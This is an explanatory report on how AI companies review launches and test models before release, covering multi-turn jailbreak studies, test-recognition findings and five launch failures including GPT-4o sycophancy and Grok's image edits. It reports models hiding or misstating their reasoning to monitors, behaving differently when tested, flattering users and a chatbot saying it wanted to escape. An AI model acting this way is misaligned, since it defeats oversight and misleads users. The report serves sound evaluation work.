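When a reviewer and a product manager disagree, someone senior has to decide. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if that meant getting in the way of someone else's launch. An executive who did so would annoy a colleague and gain nothing. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, thought that leaders supported the work up to a point, since otherwise her team would not have existed. But they had not given it enough staff or the power to require changes before a launch.

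In 2019, leaders mostly acted when something outside the company frightened them. Rakova's participants named disastrous press coverage as the most common reason, and some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One collected screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in models due for deployment.

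Concern for reputation is an unreliable motive for early review, because before launch there is no scandal and the danger is easy to dismiss. It also directs attention to harms that are likely to make the news. An executive concerned about reputation might never worry about ordinary receipt fraud, even if it cost more people money than a bias that made headlines.

Support can also disappear when a company reorganises. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried, so he risked repeating their projects. Frequent reorganisation especially hurts staff whose influence depends on personal relationships. They may spend a year winning the trust of a product manager who then moves to another division. A rule that includes reviewers in every risky launch would still apply after the manager left, although a new executive could neglect it.

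### Protection for people who object

Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He had realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch or after it, he would be the one to notice and would in effect have to be "the whistle-blower", without any protection. He also thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the process did not provide for it and she had to appeal to leadership.

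Some staff face more risk than others when they raise concerns. Many of Ali's interviewees said people from marginalised groups felt this pressure more, partly because their experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up. Many also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Several of Rakova's participants said colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered for a responsible AI team saw ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

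Fear of this kind would also make the evidence that boards and outside evaluators use less reliable. If reviewers expect an objection to harm their careers, the decision record may contain no dissent even when half of them have doubts. Laws such as California's SB 53 protect some employees from retaliation, but few people will want to rely on a lawsuit to raise a doubt about a filter. A company could instead ask every reviewer to write down the most serious remaining problem before approving a launch. Raising concerns would then be part of the job, and anyone who listed no problem would have to explain why.

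Conference participants in Rakova's study noted that such reforms depend on one another. One group proposed regular meetings where employees could comment on the company's values, but staff would speak frankly only if they already felt safe from punishment.

### What staff told Axios about unreleased models

The most direct recent account from inside frontier companies is an Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

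The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

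An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson gave the example of delaying a recent model's training to allow for more security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

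Two dozen is a lot of sources for an article of this kind, but we can't tell from that number how widespread the fears are. Some of the sources were outside the companies, and Mills does not say how many came from each company or whether any of them reviewed launches. Alarmed employees also have more reason to contact a reporter than satisfied ones.

People who gave their names support part of the account. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". The post quoted an essay in which the company's chief executive called for a slower pace, so it supports the claim that staff are worried but not the claim that executives are out of touch. Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions an unnamed former safety employee who called the company's safety culture broken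 and wanted Silicon Valley to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts.

If companies do keep their strongest models to themselves, the important decision will be whether to let staff use them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers see risks in internal testing and use as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that much less is known about how companies make these decisions than about how they release models to the public, and cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for them. The older interviews are of limited help because they are about products heading for a launch, while a model for internal use may have no launch date or product manager.

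In response to the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. In a hearing, lawmakers could ask which models the employees meant, what the reviewers had recommended and whether anyone had overruled them. Employees bound by confidentiality agreements might need legal protection before answering.

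## What tests before release can show

Test results predict what will happen after a model's launch only if the test inputs resemble real use, the model behaves the same way during testing as after launch, and the testers can recognise a bad answer. Recent experiments give some reason to doubt all three conditions, though they also suggest that some tests predict much better than others.

### One message or a whole conversation

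Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and count how often it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whole conversations too, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could be innocent on its own, but together they reveal that the user is looking for vulnerable people to defraud.

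To test how a model responds to fraudsters, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user, because a real fraudster adapts to the answers and a fixed list of follow-up questions can't. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

Anthropic also warns against counting every refusal as a success. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and its own self-harm tests measure both. In tests that covered only the first message of a conversation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 did well, responding appropriately to 98.6 per cent of requests involving clear risk and refusing 0.075 per cent of harmless ones.

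Cisco, a networking and security company, also measured the effect of longer conversations, testing 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time and attacks over several turns between 8 and 88 per cent, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18 per cent with single prompts to 73 per cent over several turns. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it went from 65 to 31 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the two kinds of test also ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on single prompts could choose the wrong model. Cisco sells AI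 security products and has an interest in alarming results, although the Amazon figures do little to serve that interest.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found a steeper decline. Three open-weight models replied safely to 85–100 per cent of first messages, but to 38–61 per cent by turn 11 and 15–44 per cent by turn 101. They used only two harmful prompts and call the result a proof of concept.

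Not every comparison finds such a gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates for eight models that could use tools. The single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often in single-turn tests and the other four in multi-turn tests. This comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in format. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that did well on single requests tended to do well in conversations too, but one fell from third place on single requests to eighth in conversations.

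Failure rates are higher per conversation than per reply partly because a longer conversation has more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 5 per cent chance of being harmful, a conversation of ten replies has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful reply. A company should therefore state whether its failure rate is per reply or per conversation. The conversation rate is usually more relevant to trust and safety staff because an abuser can also make repeated attempts.

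Staff also need realistic conversations for their tests. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked with law enforcement to design tests on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives (*A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*). In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) introduced a four-turn test for medical chatbots because real users push back after a refusal, add urgency and invoke authority. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draws on real chats instead, including 229 that would have passed a test of only the first reply because the first violation came later.

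### Checking forecasts against real use

None of these studies checked whether test scores matched what users later encountered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) did this for several GPT-5 series models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted how often these replies were deceptive, sexual or otherwise unacceptable, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

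The researchers compared this simulation method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by at least half. Where both methods applied, the simulation correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Difficult prompts are still useful for showing what a model does under pressure, but a better score on them is weak evidence that users will see less of the problem.

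The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as it was with the previous model. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which engineers could fix.

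A new feature is harder to forecast than a new model, because it has no past conversations to replay. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, so it would not have covered a chatbot that edits uploaded photos. A company could collect suitable requests during a limited release and use them to test the next version. But the study measured how often a model misbehaved, and no comparable experiment has measured how many people were harmed after a launch.

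Outside assessors can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given problem about 64 per cent of the time. That beats chance, but OpenAI's private data gave more accurate estimates.

### When models recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because a model may be able to tell them apart from real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, was often an obvious clue. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

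Spotting a test when asked is different from spotting one unprompted. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in tests for deception and cheating, depending on the test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. In real use, it did so in 0.018 per cent of cases.

Models that recognise a test may behave better or worse in it than they do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which models that often reasoned about how people were overseeing them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this depends partly on what a model takes the test to be about. A company therefore can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even when the rates were wrong.

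Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that make the scenarios in its automated auditing tool more realistic. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Writing on Redwood Research's blog, one critic of these assessments was unsure whether current methods alone would reliably catch a frontier model with harmful goals a year later.

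To test for everyday abuse, testers can use the wording of real requests, including spelling mistakes and innocent small talk. They can also rely more on controls outside the model. A filter that only scores finished images gives an image the same score in a test as after launch, so it is easier to test than a model's judgement.

### What adding a model card changed

Test results often end up in a model card. *What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment on how adding a card affects a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

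The researchers added the cards to 42 models in two batches. Downloads rose by 29 per cent in the batch of 16, with no significant change among the controls, and by about 2 per cent in the batch of 26, much the same as among the controls. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the sample of 42 models is too small to be sure.

Even the larger increase in downloads is weak evidence about safety. The models did not change, so any benefit would have to come from people choosing or using them more carefully, which the researchers did not measure. If a card makes a faulty model look trustworthy, more downloads could mean more harm. The cards also came after release, so the experiment did not test whether writing one earlier would lead a developer to find and fix a problem. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some product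 teams to write a card before the launch decision and count the changes each team makes.

### A worked example: 100 harmful images a day

A hypothetical image editor handles 10 million requests a day, and the company's rules prohibit 0.2 per cent of them. The model declines most of the prohibited requests, and a filter checks the images it produces.

| Step | Number a day |
|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000,000 |
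| Prohibited requests (0.2%) | 20,000 |
| Prohibited requests left after the model declines 95% | 1,000 |
| Harmful images left after the filter catches 90% of those | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 9,980,000 |
| Permitted requests that the filter blocks by mistake (0.5%) | 49,900 |

Together, the two safeguards stop 99.5 per cent of prohibited requests, but the editor still produces 100 harmful images a day. The filter blocks 50,800 requests in total, and only 900 of those, under 2 per cent, are prohibited, because permitted requests are so much more common. If the company automatically suspended an account after every block, it would penalise users for about 55 permitted requests for each prohibited one.

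The accuracy assumed for this filter may be optimistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful. The comparison is loose because the method monitors conversations and does not block images. A filter with those rates would let through 220 harmful images a day and wrongly block 99,800 requests.

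The company also has to measure the 90 per cent on images from prohibited requests that the model failed to decline, because those are the images the filter has to catch. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also produce an image that the filter is less likely to flag. If the filter catches 90 per cent of harmful images in general but only half of these, 500 get past it each day.

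### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers send the complete system 600 prohibited requests and it stops them all. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance that one test produces no failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can use this formula to work out how high *p* could plausibly be.

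At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, we can rule out any failure rate that would produce no failures in *n* tests less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest failure rate we can't rule out is therefore the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

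After 600 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. That is exactly the invented editor's failure rate on prohibited requests, so a perfect score would only just rule out 100 harmful images a day. Lowering the limit to 20 a day, or 0.1 per cent of prohibited requests, would take 3,000 tests without a failure. If the testers drew their 600 requests from all traffic, nearly all would be harmless, and the 0.5 per cent limit would apply to all 10 million daily requests. That would allow up to 50,000 harmful images a day.

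Requiring a perfect score also means rejecting some good systems. An editor with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would fail at least one of 600 tests about 45 per cent of the time. The company could allow one failure, but it would need more tests for the same confidence, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

### What a small release can reveal

An editor with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 600 tests. If it passes and the company releases it to a random 1 per cent of users, it will handle 100,000 requests a day and produce about one harmful image daily.

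If people report one harmful image in ten, the chance that nobody reports any of the seven is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. A first week without reports is therefore weak evidence that the editor is safe. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, the company would need about 30 harmful images, which would take a month at this scale. A 10 per cent release would shorten that to three days, but about 30 people would still be hurt first. The true reporting rate for fake nudes might be much lower, because the person in the picture may not know it exists.

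The company can look for harmful images itself, but random sampling is inefficient when only about one image in 100,000 is harmful. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random images would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. Reviewers would do better to check images that only just passed the filter and requests from accounts that the filter had recently blocked.

The company will also learn very little about abuse if the early users are volunteers who make a tenth as many prohibited requests, because it should then expect less than one harmful image in the first week.

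### From the numbers to a decision

The company first has to decide how much harm it will accept, and it cannot settle this by calculation. Suppose it will accept one harmful image a day during the 1 per cent release and 20 a day after general release. It assumes that one reviewer can check 250 cases a day and that one in 50 blocked users will appeal.

| Decision | 1% release | General release |
|---|---|---|
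| Release condition | No failures in 600 new prohibited requests | No failures in 3,000 new prohibited requests, and 30 days at 1% without a rollback |
| Requests the filter blocks | About 500 a day | About 50,000 a day |
| Reviewer capacity | 2 people to check every block | 4 people to check about 1,000 appeals a day |
| Reports of harmful images expected at the accepted limit | 0.7 a week | 2 a day |
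| Rollback trigger | 3 confirmed reports in a week | 7 confirmed reports in a day |

The small release is a good time to measure the false-alarm rate, because two people can check every block. After general release, checking every block would take 200. The company would also need reviewers for user reports, many of which will be unfounded, and staff to cover weekends and holidays.

The triggers allow for chance. In the 1 per cent release, an editor performing at the accepted limit would still draw three or more reports, enough to set off the trigger, in about 3 per cent of weeks. An editor ten times worse would set it off in 97 per cent of weeks, but one three times worse would do so in only about 35 per cent. A trigger of two reports would catch more problems, but would also switch off an acceptable editor in about one week in six. After general release, seven reports in a day would occur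 by chance once or twice a year. A single confirmed image of an undressed child could still be enough to switch the editor off.

Cisco instead proposes holding a model for further review if attacks in the most vulnerable categories succeed over three percentage points more often than before. It would also require a manual review if single-turn and multi-turn results differed by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models it tested. These rules are easy to apply, but a three-point change can be large in practice. If the invented model declined 92 per cent of prohibited requests rather than 95, it would produce 160 harmful images a day, up from 100.

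### Attackers who adapt and tests that overlap

The calculation assumes that every prohibited request has the same small chance of success, but a determined abuser who fails will reword the request and try again. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, 20 independent attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and about 140 attempts have an even chance. Limiting repeated attempts may therefore prevent more harm than slightly improving the filter.

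Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it. If 1,000 of the 20,000 daily prohibited requests used a shared method that worked half the time, the total would rise from 100 harmful images a day to about 595. The original 600 tests would still be accurate for the old requests, but tests drawn from past abuse, however many, can't set an upper limit on the harm from a method nobody has tried yet.

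Testers can try to find ways around safeguards before attackers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's biological weapons filters. By the company's own assessment, the system met the goal of matching or beating the outsiders it pays to find flaws through bug bounties. Developers have to rely on monitoring to find the methods that testers miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 their method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

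The rule of three also requires independent tests, and 600 prompts may provide far fewer than 600. Suppose testers write 60 requests and have a model reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run about 60 tests. The limit is then 5 per cent, or 1,000 harmful images a day. Adding more rewordings would make the test look more thorough but would not lower the limit.

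Using the same tests during development and for the release decision causes a similar problem. The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection to the system card for Claude 4, which describes running the same tests on many versions during training and using the results to guide it. If a company adjusts a model until it passes and then releases it, the released model will pass whether or not the underlying problem is gone. The separate test set recommended earlier therefore helps only if the developers never see it and the company saves it for the release decision.

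Even new tests can mislead if a team keeps testing new versions until one passes. If engineers made 14 versions of the invented editor without really improving it, and ran 600 new tests on each, there would be about an even chance that at least one version passed. The decision record should therefore include every attempt, because a reviewer who sees only the passing result cannot correct for the failed ones.

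Finally, a person or an automated grader has to decide which results count as failures. Kumari notes that an AI grader may mark a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. If the grader misses one failure in five, a clean result on 600 tests gives an upper estimate of 125 harmful images a day from the editor, instead of 100. Anthropic recommends comparing automated graders with human experts and reporting how often they agree. Trust and safety reviewers could do this for the image editor by grading a few hundred results themselves before seeing the automated grades.

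## Product launches that went wrong

Good tests help only if a company runs them before a launch and acts on the results. Five cases from 2022 to 2026 show different ways companies can fail to do this. The cases became known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often launches fail or how often a review prevents harm.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a pre-release review process for GPT-4 long before the public heard of the model. Microsoft says the two companies established the process for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board was to review any model that reached certain capability thresholds before its first release or its use in a later product.

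In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used an OpenAI model. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and said the board had approved the tests only afterwards. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test.

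In February 2023, soon after Microsoft announced the new Bing, its chatbot declared its love for a New York Times columnist and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing of the chatbot to November 2022 and says its problems were already evident then. Fortune (2023) also found that Indian users appeared to have encountered it months before the launch.

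The review gate failed because Microsoft could give the public access to the model without going through the gate. The people using Bing in the small test in one country were members of the public, though staff may have thought of the test as research. A company can guard against this by treating any test on the public as a release and configuring its servers to block outside users from a new model until reviewers have entered their approval.

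According to Microsoft's description of the board, GPT-4 went through the review process. This may well be accurate, but the description does not mention that some of the public had used the model before the review. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 wrote the odd replies in India, because Microsoft had tested chatbots built on older models there too. Neither company appears to have said how it changed the board's procedures afterwards.

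### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released it despite some testers' doubts. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That could be dangerous for someone thinking of giving up their medication, for example.

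The company describes four kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in long, informal use by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
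| A/B test | Whether a small group of users preferred the new version to the old one | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch sycophancy, which mainly endangers the person asking the question. A trust and safety team that only lists ways to misuse a product could easily miss it too. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it.

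The problem came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers using several signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

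People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was likely to favour the flattery that the training had introduced. A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, even though its measurements looked good. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

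In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the fuller one, published three days later, to a good report on a service outage. The longer account is more useful to other companies because it describes the tests that passed as well as the one that was missing.

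OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination (stating invented facts), deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rule, staff can block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results are good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

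The rule is an improvement, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough to delay a release. Testers will probably find something slightly off in many harmless updates, and a company that waited every time would release very little. A better response is to turn the doubt into a test. For example, staff could describe the same bad business plan to the model twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a competitor's, and compare its advice. If the model praises the plan only when it is presented as the user's, testers can show that result to whoever makes the decision.

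OpenAI has not said how many testers raised doubts, who made the decision or whether the update seriously harmed anyone. No outsider appears to have checked the company's explanation of the cause, which it described as an early assessment.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Several groups of reviewers at Meta approved a harmful rule that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The rule was in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Reuters reported on in August 2025. The document told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

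According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. That is more scrutiny than many policies get, but each group may have looked mainly for problems in its own field. A lawyer checking whether a sentence is legal may approve one that a child-safety specialist would reject at once.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had not enforced its rules consistently. His statement does not fully explain how the passages got there. The standards forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had apparently considered where to draw the line.

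Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and stop discussing self-harm with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls. That month, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. The messages showed safety staff objecting to romantic chatbots that were available to minors. Meta replied that the state had selected the documents to give a misleading picture, and that they showed its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

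It is also unclear how often the chatbots behaved as the standards permitted. The standards show what Meta's reviewers would have accepted, but a company would have to examine real conversations to find out how many children were affected.

A company could require a child-safety specialist to approve every example involving a minor, and show a sample of the examples to people outside the project who haven't spent months negotiating the wording. Another general sign-off would probably not have helped, because an unacceptable answer is much easier to notice in a single example than in a 200-page document.

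### Grok's image editing on X

In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit pictures posted there by asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, without permission from the person pictured. Users soon began asking Grok to show women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and some made similar requests about children. Grok often posted the results as public replies, so the victim's friends and colleagues could see them.

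The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count included pictures of adults in swimwear, and the group did not establish how many images showed real people who hadn't consented. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement does not rule out the group's estimate, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

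xAI had reason to expect this abuse. In May 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Grok would respond to requests to undress women in photographs by showing them in underwear or swimwear. That August, The Verge found that Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The new feature put a similar ability next to hundreds of millions of photographs of real people.

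Neither X nor xAI appears to have said who reviewed the feature or which tests it passed. CNN reported in January 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. This suggests that the team had little influence, but it does not show what anyone said about this launch.

X added its main safeguards only after the images had spread. On 9 January, it restricted image requests in public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then abuse the feature, but anyone willing to pay still could. On 14 January, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. When Reuters journalists later tested Grok on photographs of themselves and their colleagues, most of their prompts still produced sexualised images.

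Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing illegal images. These authorities could act quickly because the abuse took place in public. If users had made the images in a private app, regulators might have learned of them much later.

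A company can prevent most of this without advanced research. Testers could have uploaded photographs of consenting adults and asked for the edits that journalists had already described. The company could also have launched without letting users edit images of people.

### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge case concerned a safeguard on a product that people were already using: OpenAI's rule on when to tell the police.

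Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. OpenAI then banned the account but did not alert the police. The following February, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

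Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. Fortune (2026) says the employees did, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province's complaint alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". If the allegations are true, the reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act, whereas if the reviewers made the decision, the problem lay more in the criteria they applied.

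*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, gives OpenAI's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The shooting came eight months after the flagged conversations, so the danger in June 2025 may not have been imminent in the ordinary sense. Staff could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the case. Testing the rule on invented conversations might have revealed this weakness, particularly if some involved a person who seemed dangerous but had no date or target in mind.

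The ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary told the Canadian government that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for finding banned users. The company then gave the account to the police. In court, OpenAI says that an account averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Since OpenAI had closed the first account in June, these figures presumably describe the second. If so, the second account was already active when OpenAI imposed the ban, and a search for linked accounts might have found it that day.

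#### How the rule changed

In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened the rule before the shooting, it could have applied the new version to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether anyone had reviewed the old cases. A company that loosens a safety threshold should re-examine at least the cases that only just fell short of the old one.

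Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that month, describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. A few cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

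OpenAI still contacts the police only when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It now applies that standard more flexibly, but it has not published its structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much the threshold has changed.

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Mint's earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year may not measure the same thing. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. More referrals could mean that OpenAI is finding more dangerous people, or that it is reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone.

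On 30 October, OpenAI also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will do. The chatbot will not reconstruct past mass attacks for any user, and it will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no violent intent. Some students with harmless questions will get worse answers, and adults whom the age-prediction system mistakes for teenagers will have to prove their age.

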